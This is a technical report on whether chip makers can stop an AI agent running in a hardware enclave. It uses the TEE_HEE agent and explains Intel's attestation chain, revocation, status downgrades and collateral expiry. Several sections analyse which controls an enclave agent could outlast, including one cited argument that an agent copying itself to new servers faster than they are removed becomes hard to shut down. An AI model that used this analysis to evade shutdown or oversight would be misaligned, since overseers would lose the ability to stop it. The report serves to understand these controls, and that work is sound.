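# Can Intel or NVIDIA Stop an AI Agent by Revoking Its Hardware Attestation?

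## What is an enclave agent, and where does it depend on the chip maker?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little or no human direction between steps. Most agents run on ordinary servers, where the administrator can read the agent's passwords, change its instructions or act in its name. An enclave agent keeps its program and secret keys inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. This is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory and code the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. People who launch an agent this way can show others that they no longer control it.

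Chip makers supply the evidence that an enclave is genuine. Intel signs certificates for machines built on its chips and can revoke them. NVIDIA has a similar role for the graphics processors that run many language models. Whether revocation would stop an agent depends on what the agent needs to keep running and on who checks the certificates.

### What the hardware protects

Intel offers two kinds of enclave. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects selected parts of an application, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects an entire virtual machine, which suits a large program such as an agent better. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how TDX does this. When the host creates a protected virtual machine, the processor generates a random key for that machine alone and uses it to encrypt the machine's memory. The key never leaves the encryption hardware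 and lasts only as long as the virtual machine. If the hypervisor (the host software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones) tries to read the protected memory, it gets zeros. If it writes there, the processor marks the altered memory as corrupt, and the virtual machine can become permanently unable to run.

So the host cannot take the agent over, but it can shut it down. Intel states in its white paper on TDX that protecting a virtual machine against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective". The host allocates processor time and memory and can withhold them, according to a review of TDX that Google engineers carried out with Intel. That review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), also found a flaw, since fixed by Intel, through which a malicious hypervisor could fully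 compromise a protected virtual machine. Because of flaws like this, a chip maker needs a way to announce that a previously trustworthy machine can no longer be trusted.

### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on Twitter (now X), shows what people have wanted from this hardware. Members of the AI developer Nous Research and of Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, built it and ran it on TDX. It was hosted on dstack, an open-source framework from the company Phala, which dates the launch to 29 October 2024. In its announcement, Nous Research criticised earlier social media agents such as the popular Truth Terminal, because a person copied the model's output into Twitter by hand and followers had only that person's word that the posts were the model's own.

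Whoever holds an Ethereum wallet's private key controls its funds, so the agent's program generated the key inside the enclave and never sent it out. A Twitter account is harder to hand over to the agent because the person who created it knows the password and can usually recover the account through a linked email address or phone number.

The builders therefore had to surrender an email account too. They chose Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program inside the enclave opened a browser, prompted the builders for the email address and password, confirmed that the account had no recovery option, and replaced the password with a new one it generated. It then logged in to Twitter, changed that password as well, set the email address as the account's contact, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. Finally, it obtained an access token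 from Twitter so that it could post through the API instead of a browser. From then on, the agent tweeted every thirty minutes.

Two features of the design limited "exclusive control." The agent's memory and the loop that drove it ran inside the enclave, but the language model did not. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. The builders also set the program to print the account credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another agent.

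### How remote attestation works

Followers could read TEE_HEE's source code on GitHub, but the builders could have published one program and launched another. Remote attestation addresses this by letting an enclave prove to a distant party what code it runs and on what hardware. On an Intel machine, this involves several steps and several keys.

It begins with measurement, the computation of a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. TDX keeps one register for the memory pages that the host loads while building the virtual machine, and four more for software that starts later. To record a new item in one of these four, the processor hashes the old contents of the register together with the new value:

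RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ value)

RTMR stands for runtime measurement register, SHA384 is a standard hash function, and the double bar joins two strings of data. Each result depends on all earlier ones, so a program that starts late cannot erase the record of what started before it. Changing one byte in a measured file changes the final value.

The enclave then requests a report of these measurements from the processor. It can attach 64 bytes of its own choosing, called the report data. A verifier can supply a random number for this field to make sure the report isn't an old one being replayed. The processor authenticates the report with a key that never leaves the chip, so at this stage only software on the same machine can check it.

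To convince a verifier on another machine, the enclave passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs in an SGX enclave on the same host. The Quoting Enclave confirms that the report came from this machine and signs it with the machine's attestation key. The signed result is called a quote.

The Quoting Enclave generated that attestation key itself, so a stranger has no reason yet to trust it. Another Intel enclave on the machine certifies the key using the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which derives from keys particular to that machine. Intel certifies the PCK by issuing a PCK certificate. To get one, the machine's operator registers the machine with Intel, which checks that the processors and their security patches are in good standing before it signs. The chain runs from Intel's root certificate, the public starting point for all such signatures, to the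 PCK certificate, then to the attestation key, and finally to the quote.

The last party involved is the relying party, which uses the attestation to decide whether to deal with the enclave. The term comes from *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A separate role, the verifier, appraises the evidence and reports a result, though one party may do both jobs. One example in the RFC is a bank that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state.

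According to Cheng and colleagues, a thorough verifier checks every signature in the chain, confirms that no key in it has been revoked, confirms that the machine's trusted computing base (TCB) is up to date, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The TCB is all the hardware, microcode and software that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure. To check for revoked keys and an outdated TCB, the verifier needs fresh data that Intel signs and publishes, called collateral, which includes certificate revocation lists.

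Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX machines, says that any party can verify a quote and choose which checks to run. Swidowski and colleagues likewise insist that customers may delegate verification to a service but must make the trust decision themselves. A workable scheme can leave out revocation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that lets users confirm offline that an agent's reply passed through a particular safety filter. The user checks the signature chain, the measurement, and a hash of the input and the response. The researchers tried altering the filter's code, the attestation document and the response, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. None of the three checks uses a revocation list, so a user who ran only those checks would accept a genuine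 quote from a machine whose certificate the vendor had already revoked.

### What TEE_HEE's quote could show

Immediately after resetting the Twitter password, TEE_HEE's program requested a quote with the account's username in the report data. Anyone who had read the code would know that the program could produce a quote with that username only after it had locked the builders out. The attestation was meant to support the claim that this code, running on a genuine Intel machine, had taken sole control of the account.

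Phala published instructions for checking the claim by establishing four things: that the hardware was genuine, that the virtual machine had booted from a known system image, that the image held no back door, and that after booting it loaded only the agent's program. Anyone could replay a short log of hashes to reproduce the value of the last runtime register in the quote, then trace the program to a published software image. Phala conceded that outsiders could not yet rebuild the system image bit for bit from its source. The configuration file that named the program also held secret access keys, so Phala could not publish it and instead supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about a file without revealing its contents. In the decoded quote, two of the four runtime registers still hold zeros, their starting value, although Phala describes them as covering part of the boot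 process. The evidence about booting therefore rests on fewer values than Phala's description suggests.

Even a perfect quote would have proved only a narrow claim. Thirty-four minutes after the builders announced TEE_HEE, an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token called $TEE, and traders wondered whether the agent was behind it. Phala answered that the attestation made it easy to verify that no link existed. Attestation can help show whether the agent's own code issued the token, but it can't identify who did. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own system. It proves that a safety filter ran, but not that the agent is safe, because a malicious developer can study the public filter and learn to get past it.

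Because the quote contained a username in place of a verifier's random number, it was evidence only of the moment of takeover. It did not show that the agent was still running a month later. The program was due to release the credentials on the seventh day, and after that the quote no longer showed that the agent alone held the account.

### What the agent needs in order to keep going

An enclave agent needs a processor that keeps executing it, access to its secret keys, and other parties willing to deal with it.

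An enclave agent depends on the machine's operator for its processor. TEE_HEE's builders could not log in to its virtual machine or change what it did, but they pointed out that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one computer that ran it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of agents that pay for their own upkeep, notes that shutting down the host can disable any agent tied to it, however much money the agent has. Attestation has little to do with this dependence. The hypervisor schedules the virtual machine, and no step in the procedure above makes the processor wait for Intel's approval before it executes the next instruction. Start-up is a partial exception, because the system then checks the security version numbers of TDX's components, which rise with security fixes, against a minimum (Swidowski and colleagues). A machine already running has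 passed that check.

An agent's access to its keys depends on where the keys come from. TEE_HEE generated its own inside the enclave and needed nobody's permission to use them. Many other designs keep the secrets elsewhere until the enclave passes attestation. In one that Cheng and colleagues describe, a virtual machine starts with its disk encrypted, sends a quote to a server that the customer controls, and receives the decryption key only if the quote passes. Such a server is called a key management service (KMS). If its operators have configured it to check Intel's revocation lists, a revocation by Intel can keep the agent from its keys. Otherwise, a revocation does not stop the server from releasing the key. Sealing, in which an enclave encrypts data so that only the same enclave on the same processor can decrypt it, involves no outside checker.

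Whether others keep dealing with an agent also depends on whether they check its attestation. Twitter accepted an access token from TEE_HEE and never asked for an attestation quote. Ethereum accepts any transaction with a valid signature, and Qu and colleagues observe that no one can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. OpenRouter answered the agent's queries without asking what hardware they came from. Only the human followers who cared whether the account was authentic relied on the attestation. If Intel had revoked the machine's certificate in the first week, some of them might have stopped believing the agent was authentic, but the tweets would have continued every half hour.

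Other agents deal with parties that check attestations more strictly. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclave techniques for AI agents, lists the decisions that can depend on an attestation: whether to release secrets to an agent, let it use a tool, or accept work it has done on another's behalf. An agent whose income comes from a service that requires a fresh, fully checked quote with every request depends on Intel far more than TEE_HEE did, even if the two run on identical machines.

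### Four senses of "stopping"

People who ask whether a vendor could stop an agent may have different outcomes in mind, and the answer can depend on which one they mean.

*Execution ends* when the agent's program is no longer running on any processor. This is what stopping an agent ordinarily means, and the machine's operator can do it at any time by switching the machine off.

*Keys are lost* when the agent can no longer use its secrets and nobody can restore them from a copy. The processor discards a virtual machine's memory key when the machine ends, so a secret that existed only in memory is lost too. If a wallet's key is lost this way, its money stays visible on the blockchain but nobody can spend it.

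*Counterparties refuse it* means that the agent still runs and holds its keys, but the people, companies or programs it deals with will no longer deal with it. They may refuse because an attestation failed, or for reasons unrelated to hardware. For example, Twitter could have suspended TEE_HEE's account under its own rules without checking Intel's certificates.

An agent *cannot restart* if it would be unable to resume with its keys after an interruption. It may run normally for months in this state, and the problem appears only when the power fails or the operator reboots the machine. The keys may still exist, encrypted on a disk or held by a KMS that will not release them to the new instance.

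Moving to a new machine raises the same difficulty as restarting. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent becomes hard to shut down once it can copy itself to new servers faster than others take the copies down, which requires it to transfer its keys and memory each time. An enclave agent must first verify that the receiving machine is a genuine enclave, because otherwise the new host could read the keys as they arrive. The old copy therefore becomes a relying party itself, and if its program checks revocation, Intel can limit which machines the agent moves to.

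Intel and NVIDIA control evidence that other people and programs may or may not check. They do not operate the agents' servers, hold the agents' keys, or own the services the agents deal with. The question is whether a chip maker can stop an enclave agent by revoking a certificate, marking a machine out of date, or no longer publishing its status lists, and if so, in which of the four senses and how soon.

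## What can Intel revoke, downgrade or stop publishing?

Intel controls attestation through a small set of signed files that verifiers download and the online service that issues certificates. It can put a certificate on a revocation list, raise the patch level it expects, change which versions of its own software it accepts, refuse to certify a machine, or stop renewing the files. These actions differ in how many machines they affect and how easily anyone can reverse them.

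### The files and who signs them

Intel's root key signs certificates for two intermediate certificate authorities, which sign the PCK certificates for individual machines (Intel, 2020). The Platform CA covers machines with several processor packages, and the Processor CA covers machines with one. The root key also certifies a separate TCB signing key, which Intel uses to sign its assessments of patch levels and its descriptions of its own enclaves.

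Besides a public key, a PCK certificate contains an identifier for the machine, sixteen security version numbers (SVNs) for the processor's hardware and firmware, and an SVN for the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), the Intel program that signs with the PCK. It also contains a code, the FMSPC, which records the processor's family, model, hardware revision, platform type and any customised version. In this report, a processor class means all machines with the same FMSPC.

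The key and certificate are specific to both a machine and a patch level. When the operator installs a security fix that raises an SVN, the machine can use a new PCK, and Intel issues a certificate for it. One machine can therefore have several valid certificates, each for a different patch level.

### Revoking a certificate

Each intermediate authority signs a certificate revocation list (CRL) of the PCK certificates it has revoked. A quote normally comes with the machine's PCK certificate, so a verifier can check the list and reject the quote if the certificate is on it. Intel used this power in November 2025 against a tool that produced fake quotes with a genuine attestation key, and told verifiers to refresh their lists so that the quotes would fail.

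A single entry affects one machine at one patch level. To exclude a machine completely, Intel would have to list all of that machine's certificates and refuse to issue more. The operator cannot choose a new key, as a website owner could, because the PCK is derived from secrets in the hardware.

Intel could undo a revocation by signing a new list without the entry or by issuing a new certificate. Its specification defines the lists' format but no procedure for reinstating a machine. If somebody has extracted the key, reinstating its certificate would also make that person's forged quotes valid again.

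Revoking an intermediate authority has a much wider effect. Intel's root authority signs its own revocation list. If that list included the Platform CA's certificate, the signature chain would fail for every machine the Platform CA had certified. Intel gives the Xeon Scalable line as an example of the multi-socket servers in its attestation system, so revoking the Platform CA would probably affect much of the server hardware that runs protected virtual machines.

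To recover, Intel would have to certify a new intermediate authority and reissue the PCK certificates. The machines could keep their keys, since only Intel's signature on them would need replacing. For some multi-processor machines, Intel stores the root keys from which it can derive the public half of each PCK. For others, it discards the root keys after issuing a certificate, so the operator would have to send the data again.

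Intel could also revoke the TCB signing certificate through the root list. Verifiers would then have to reject the signed patch-level verdicts for every SGX and TDX machine, along with the signed descriptions of Intel's enclaves. Intel could certify a replacement key and re-sign the same files without changing anything on the machines.

No higher authority can revoke Intel's root certificate. Verifiers accept it because their software includes a copy, so Intel could abandon the root only by persuading people to change that software.

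### Downgrading a class of processors

Revocation lists cover individual certificates, but most security flaws affect a whole processor design. For these flaws, Intel publishes a TCB Info file for each processor class, with separate versions for SGX and TDX. The file contains a sorted list of TCB levels, each with a set of minimum SVNs and a status. A machine gets the status of the highest level whose minimums it meets.

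Intel defines seven status values for a platform:

- *UpToDate* means that the machine's patch level is current.
- *SWHardeningNeeded* means that the patch level is current, but known issues may require extra protections in the enclave's own code.
- *ConfigurationNeeded* means that the patch level is current, but the operator may need to change the machine's settings.
- *ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded* combines the two previous conditions.
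- *OutOfDate* means that the patch level is outdated.
- *OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded* means that the patch level is outdated and the settings may also need changing.
- *Revoked* means that Intel no longer considers a platform at this level trustworthy.

The Revoked status is separate from certificate revocation. A machine at a Revoked level can have a valid, unrevoked certificate, and the operator may be able to move it out of that level by installing updates. A certificate can be revoked even if the machine is fully patched.

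To find a TDX machine's status, a verifier reads the processor class from the PCK certificate and fetches the matching TCB Info, which lists several levels. Starting at the top level, it compares the certificate's sixteen hardware and firmware SVNs with that level's minimums, then the PCE's SVN, then the TDX SVNs from the quote. If every SVN meets its minimum, the verifier uses that level's status. If any is too low, it moves down to the next level.

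Suppose a class of processors had only four numbers to check, one each for the microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor that Intel can update), the loader that starts the TDX module, the PCE, and the TDX module itself. The TDX module is the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines on each host. The levels and values below are invented.

| List | Microcode | Loader | PCE | TDX module | Status |
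|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Old, level 1 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 5 | UpToDate |
| Old, level 2 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| Old, level 3 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 3 | Revoked |
| New, level 1 | 8 | 3 | 13 | 5 | UpToDate |
| New, level 2 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| New, level 3 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| New, level 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 3 | Revoked |

An agent's machine has the values 7, 3, 13 and 5. On the old list it meets all four minimums at level 1, so its status is UpToDate. Intel then finds a flaw in the microcode, releases a fix with SVN 8 and signs the new list. The machine now fails at level 1 because 7 is less than 8, but it meets every minimum at level 2, so its status becomes OutOfDate. Nothing on the machine has changed, and its certificate is still valid.

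A single low value can lower a machine's status even when its other values are high. A second machine has the new microcode but an older PCE, with the values 8, 3, 12 and 5. It doesn't meet the top three levels of the new list because each requires a PCE of at least 13. It matches level 4 and gets the status Revoked, even though its microcode is newer than the first machine's. A machine that meets no level at all has no status, and Intel treats its TCB level as unsupported.

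The real comparison can involve 33 numbers, but a single one can decide the result. In the sample SGX list that Intel publishes for developers, the two levels have the same minimums for all sixteen hardware and firmware components. They differ only in the PCE's minimum, which is 11 for UpToDate and 5 for OutOfDate.

An operator can usually reverse a downgrade by installing the fix. In the example, the first machine would update to microcode 8, obtain a certificate for the new patch level and match level 1 again. The verifier can detect an update to the TDX module without a new certificate, because it reads the module's version from the quote.

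Relying parties make their own trust decisions, so they can also disregard the status. If a machine is out of date only because it lacks fixes for very minor flaws, Intel accepts that a relying party may treat it as current and bear the risk. To help with this judgement, the file can include the numbers of the advisories behind a level's status.

Intel serves two editions of TCB Info during a TCB recovery, "early" and "standard". The standard edition commonly follows twelve months after public disclosure. Verifiers that use different editions can give the same machine different statuses on the same day.

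### Changing which Intel software verifiers accept

A verifier also has to know that the Quoting Enclave, which signed the quote, is a real and current Intel program. Intel publishes a signed file for this, called an enclave identity. The file includes a hash that identifies the enclave's signer, a product number, the permitted settings, and a list of SVNs, each marked UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked.

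The verifier first checks the program's signer, product number and settings. If any does not match, the verifier cannot accept the program as Intel's Quoting Enclave. If all three match, it looks up the program's security version number (SVN). In one of Intel's samples, the enclave is UpToDate at SVN 6 and OutOfDate at 5, 4, 2 and 1.

If Intel raised the required SVN in this file, quotes from older versions of the Quoting Enclave would become OutOfDate. Changing the signer hash would be more severe, because verifiers would reject quotes from every version signed with the previous key. Either change would apply across processor classes, because Intel publishes one identity for the SGX Quoting Enclave and one for its TDX counterpart, not one per FMSPC. The TEE_HEE agent, for example, depended on the TDX Quoting Enclave.

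Rejecting a version of the Quoting Enclave would have a wide effect, but the fix could be fairly simple. The Quoting Enclave is software, so operators could install a new version once Intel released one. Intel could also publish an identity that accepted the old version again.

Intel describes the TDX modules it accepts in the TCB Info file for each processor class. When a class supports several major versions of the module, the file can give each a separate identity with its own signer hash and levels, so Intel can mark one version Revoked while another remains UpToDate. Operators of affected machines could recover by moving to a version Intel accepts. Someone who launched an agent on a rented server cannot switch versions, because the host controls the module.

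Intel also publishes an identity for its Quote Verification Enclave, a program that checks quotes inside SGX for a relying party. If Intel marked that program out of date, the relying party would have reason to doubt the checks the program had run, but the status of the agent's own machine would not change.

### Refusing to register a machine or issue certificates

Intel can also act before a verifier sees any quote. A machine with several processor packages must supply a platform manifest before it can get PCK certificates. The manifest contains the root keys the machine has established and evidence that its processors are genuine. At registration, Intel rejects any machine with an invalid or revoked processor package. Single-processor machines don't have to register first, but they still have to request a certificate from Intel.

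Intel can use registration to reinforce certificate revocation. A multi-processor machine establishes its own root keys, so it might establish new ones and ask Intel to certify it as a new platform. The old revocation entries would not cover the new certificates. To prevent this, Intel could mark the processor package itself as revoked and refuse the request.

The service also returns no certificate if it does not support the machine's identifier, if the requested patch level is below the minimum, or if the operator has not supplied a new manifest after a TCB recovery. Intel does not currently require a subscription to request a PCK certificate, although users without one share a limit on requests. Cancelling a subscription would therefore be a weak way to cut someone off.

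If Intel refuses to issue certificates, new machines are affected most because they have none to show. A machine that already has one can keep using it. PCK certificates last about seven years, and operators can store them locally in a Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS), software that Intel (2023) designed so that attestation could run without depending on Intel's online services. Unless Intel also revokes the existing certificates, verifiers get no new reason to reject the machine.

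The effect grows at the next security update. If the operator installs the required microcode but Intel will not issue a certificate for the new patch level, the caching service falls back on the best certificate it has, according to Intel's guide to the software. That certificate still contains the old SVNs, so a verifier comparing them with the new TCB Info would find the machine out of date, even though the operator has applied the fix.

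Intel's service can also withhold a new certificate when Intel hasn't decided to exclude the machine. If Intel announces a TCB recovery before a multi-processor machine has installed the microcode, the service returns "Not available" in place of the new certificate. The operator can patch the machine, send a new manifest and try again, but only Intel can reverse a deliberate refusal.

### Letting the data expire

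Intel could disrupt attestation without revoking anything, because verifiers need recent collateral. The lists and verdicts expire far sooner than the certificates do.

| Item | Period of validity |
|---|---|
| Root certificate | Until 31 December 2049 |
| Intermediate authority certificates | About 15 years |
| TCB signing certificate | About 7 years |
| PCK certificates | About 7 years |
| Revocation list signed by the root authority | 1 year |
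| Revocation lists for PCK certificates | 30 days |
| TCB Info | 30 days |
| Identities of Intel's enclaves | 30 days |

The certificate periods come from Intel's specification. The breakdown for the revocation lists comes from Automata, a company that supplies attestation tools for smart contracts. Intel's guidance gives 30 days for collateral in general and does not mention a longer period for the root list.

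Each file includes a date called nextUpdate. Intel tells operators to treat it as an expiry date and says it currently falls 30 days after download. After that date, a strict verifier stops relying on the file and can't complete its checks without it, so it rejects the quote even if the machine is fully patched and Intel has never revoked its certificate. Automata's *Attestation Collateral* warns that stale data can make a valid environment fail verification, and the company notes elsewhere that a missing or expired file can be hard to notice until a service breaks.

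If Intel stopped signing new collateral, strict verifiers would fail over roughly a month, beginning with those that refresh least often. The caching service refreshes its data at 1 a.m. every day by default, so a typical cache would have almost 30 days left before its data expired. An operator who carries files by hand to a machine without internet access might have downloaded them four weeks earlier and have only two days left.

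What a cache does at that point depends on its settings. In one mode it contacts Intel whenever it lacks a valid copy, and it can return an error if it cannot retrieve the file. In other modes, during normal operation, it uses only the copies it already has, so the verifier must check the date itself. A verifier that ignores nextUpdate would continue to accept quotes based on old verdicts and would miss every later revocation.

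The machines affected would depend on which file Intel stopped renewing. Intel issues TCB Info by processor class, so it could stop renewing the file for only one class. Letting a PCK revocation list lapse would affect every machine certified by the intermediate authority that issued the list, and letting the TDX Quoting Enclave's identity lapse would affect TDX machines of every class. Intel could reverse any of these by signing a new file, and verifiers would recover when they downloaded it.

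The certificate that signs the collateral also expires. Intel's TCB signing certificate was due to expire on 21 May 2025, and a developer, jun_kimura_dc, raised this on Intel's support forum. An Intel representative replied that a new certificate had been issued that day, and the developer confirmed that the service still worked. The developer then asked what verifiers should do when the signing certificate expires before the nextUpdate date in a file it has signed. A strict verifier that checks both dates would have to stop accepting the file at the earlier one.

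This was a routine renewal, but the same key signs the TCB Info for every class and the identities of Intel's enclaves. If the certificate had expired without a replacement, strict verifiers could have rejected quotes from all of Intel's SGX and TDX machines, including those whose TCB Info was only a day old.

### Retiring old processors

Intel also withdraws positive attestation results from processors on a schedule. Every product has an End of Servicing Updates date, after which Intel stops providing security updates to the general market, though it may offer extended servicing for a fee. After the later End of Servicing Lifetime date, Intel neither assesses the product for vulnerabilities nor provides updates.

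Intel told developers that passing these dates changes a machine's attestation result only at the next TCB recovery. After the first date, Intel adds a notice numbered INTEL-DOC-10000 to the product's TCB Info, stating that general servicing has ended and that customers may be able to pay Intel for further servicing. After the second, it adds INTEL-DOC-10001, and a machine with this notice cannot get any positive attestation result, such as UpToDate.

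Both rules assume that the verifier requests either the early edition of the collateral or the newest edition by number. A verifier that uses the standard edition may keep getting the older status for some time. If no TCB recovery occurs after the lifetime date, the notice does not appear, and passing that date does not change the machine's status.

The end of servicing affects an entire processor product, including machines with every update installed. An operator who falls behind during a normal TCB recovery can catch up by installing the fix. Once servicing ends, Intel provides no further fixes, so the operator's practical remedy is to replace the hardware and move the agent. Relying parties can still accept the old machine, but they would be trusting a processor whose new flaws Intel no longer investigates.

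### Revocation under the older EPID scheme

Intel's earlier attestation system for SGX used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme. Each processor joined a group and received its own private key. Anyone with the group's public key could confirm that a member had signed a quote, but could not tell which one. According to slides from a 2016 talk by Ittai Anati of Intel (Anati, 2016, in *TEE*), the machine first proved to Intel's provisioning server that its processor was genuine and then registered its EPID key. If an update raised a hardware or firmware SVN, the machine had to contact the server again and register a new key pair.

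Because an EPID quote did not identify the machine, Intel could not revoke an ordinary machine certificate and used three kinds of revocation list instead. If a private key had leaked, Intel could list the key, and the verifier could test whether it had produced a given signature. If Intel had only a suspicious signature, it could list the signature, and other machines in the group then had to prove, without identifying themselves, that their keys had not produced it. Intel could also revoke the entire group, which excluded every member.

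Relying parties sent EPID quotes to an attestation service that Intel ran and has since closed. Intel checked the quotes against its revocation lists there, so a new entry could take effect the next time somebody submitted a quote. Under the current scheme, relying parties with stored copies of Intel's data can keep verifying quotes for a while if Intel's servers go down, but they can miss a revocation until they refresh those copies.

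### Reach and reversibility

| Power | Machines affected | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a PCK certificate on the revocation list | One machine at one patch level | Intel signs a new list without the entry or issues a new certificate |
| Revoke an intermediate authority | All machines that the authority certified | Intel certifies a replacement and reissues the PCK certificates |
| Lower the status of a TCB level | Machines of one processor class at that level | The operator installs the fix and obtains a new certificate, or Intel revises the file |
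| Change the accepted Quoting Enclave | SGX or TDX machines of any class with the rejected version | The operator installs an accepted version, or Intel revises the file |
| Change the accepted TDX module | Machines of one processor class with the rejected version | The host installs an accepted version, or Intel revises the file |
| Refuse registration or certificates | One machine, immediately if it is new or at the next required update if it already has a certificate | Intel grants a later request |
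| Let collateral expire | All machines covered by the expired file, if verifiers enforce its date | Intel signs a new file and verifiers download it |
| End servicing for a product | All machines with that processor, after the next TCB recovery | The operator replaces the hardware |

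## How long does it take before an outdated machine is rejected?

Intel routinely issues security fixes and marks machines without them out of date. It opened four rounds of this process, called TCB recoveries, between November 2024 and February 2026. If an agent's host misses one of these fixes, a relying party might reject the agent's quotes the next day, a year later or never. The delay depends on when Intel changes its assessment of the machine, which version of that assessment the relying party uses, and how the relying party acts on it.

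### One recovery from disclosure to rejection

On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed a set of flaws in the TDX module and opened trusted computing base (TCB) recovery 21. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* classifies them as out-of-bounds reads and writes, in which software accesses memory outside the area meant for it.

Intel generally discloses a flaw only once a fix exists, according to a later advisory (Intel, 2026). For recovery 21, the fix was a new version of the module, numbered 1.5.24 for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable servers. The formal recovery can come later than the fix. In an advisory that became part of recovery 20, Intel released the microcode immediately and said only that it would plan a TCB recovery after public disclosure.

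Next, Intel signs a new TCB Info file in which only the new module's security version number, or a higher one, has the status UpToDate. The status of a server still running the old module then changes to OutOfDate.

Operators then have to patch, and the work varies a good deal between recoveries. In recovery 21 they only had to replace the module and didn't have to fetch a new certificate. Some hypervisors can replace the module while the server runs, and the others need a warm reset.

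In August 2025, Recovery 20 required a new BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) on most TDX servers, because Intel's attestation counts some microcode fixes only when the processor loads them from the BIOS chip. Operators get the BIOS from whoever built the server, so they cannot finish until the manufacturer releases an update. After this kind of fix, they must also register the machine with Intel again and obtain a PCK certificate for the new patch level. Some operators have followed this procedure and still found their machines out of date. For these cases, Intel's *Encountered Error*, a support article from 2023, recommends installing the manufacturer's newest BIOS and resetting the machine's SGX settings.

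The last delay comes from verifiers. Intel's terms of use do not allow production systems to request collateral from its service each time they check a quote, so verifiers use stored copies, which may be a day old or almost 30 days old. An operator who ignored recovery 21 would therefore get different results from different verifiers.

| What the verifier does | When it first finds the unpatched server OutOfDate |
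|---|---|
| Requests the "early" edition and refreshes nightly | About 11 February 2026 |
| Requests the "early" edition and refreshes only when a copy expires | By 12 March 2026 |
| Requests the default edition and refreshes nightly | About 11 February 2027 |
| Requests the default edition and refreshes only when a copy expires | By 12 March 2027 |
| Ignores expiry dates and never refreshes | Never |

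The table assumes that the server has every earlier fix and that Intel keeps to its published schedule. Most of the difference comes from the choice of edition.

### Why Intel publishes two editions

Software that requests TCB Info from Intel's certification service can include a parameter called "update". If its value is "early", the service returns the collateral for the newest recovery, which is available from the day of public disclosure. The default value, "standard", returns collateral that Intel first published at least twelve months before, so a developer who doesn't know about the parameter gets the older collateral.

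The dates for recoveries 19 to 21 come from Intel's current page, and those for recovery 18 from an earlier edition of Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*.

| Recovery | Machines concerned | "Early" edition | "Standard" edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | SGX and TDX | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2025 |
| 19 | SGX, and TDX on one Xeon 6 family | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | SGX and TDX | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
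| 21 | TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Because recoveries come more often than once a year, the standard edition, which is the default, can be several behind. In March 2026, a verifier using "early" checked TDX machines against recovery 21, while one using the default still checked against recovery 18. In October 2026 the default is recovery 20, so a server without February's module fix still counts as UpToDate under it, eight months after Intel made the flaws public.

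On 11 August 2026 Intel disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, along with fixes. One flaw could let an attacker who already controls the host's system software gain privileges and read protected information. The affected versions include 1.5.28, which is newer than the version that satisfied recovery 21. The advisory doesn't give a recovery number or enforcement dates. If Intel applies its usual twelve months, the default edition will not reflect these flaws until August 2027 at the earliest.

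Intel says it introduced the delay because changing a machine's status on the day of disclosure could lead a relying party to refuse a large share of its own users before they had a chance to update. Under the older EPID scheme, Intel checked every quote itself and gave all machines the same fixed grace period. Some software vendors wanted a longer period and others wanted none, but Intel could not reasonably run a separate policy for each. Under the present scheme, whoever verifies the quote decides how long the grace period lasts.

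The delay applies to TCB Info and the identities of Intel's own enclaves, which come in early and standard editions, according to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice that Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel posted on the company's support forum. It does not apply to certificate revocation lists, which have no such editions. If Intel revoked the PCK certificate of an agent's machine, the revocation would reach every verifier that enforces expiry dates within about 30 days, whichever edition of TCB Info it uses. Revocation is therefore much faster than a downgrade.

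### How a host could pass off the old edition

The two editions also created a security problem, which Jethro Beekman of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, described in May 2025. Intel signs both editions, and both are valid at the same time. Beekman (2025) wrote in *Act now* that a verifier that trusted only Intel's root certificate could not tell which edition it had. Verifiers do not always fetch the file from Intel themselves. If the company that runs the server supplies the file, it can hand over the older edition, and its unpatched server will pass.

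Beekman thought this had been tolerable while the editions were close together. He says they were at most six weeks apart until 2024, although Intel's 2023 guidance gives a gap of roughly six to eight weeks. Intel kept the outdated file valid for up to six months after disclosure for the recovery of 12 March 2024, and for up to twelve months for the recovery of 12 November 2024. A provider could then put off security updates for a year, and its customers could not detect the delay.

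Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers. Each TCB Info file contains one of these numbers, which rises by one with every recovery. Verifiers could already read the number in the file they received, but before the list they had no signed statement of which numbers were current.

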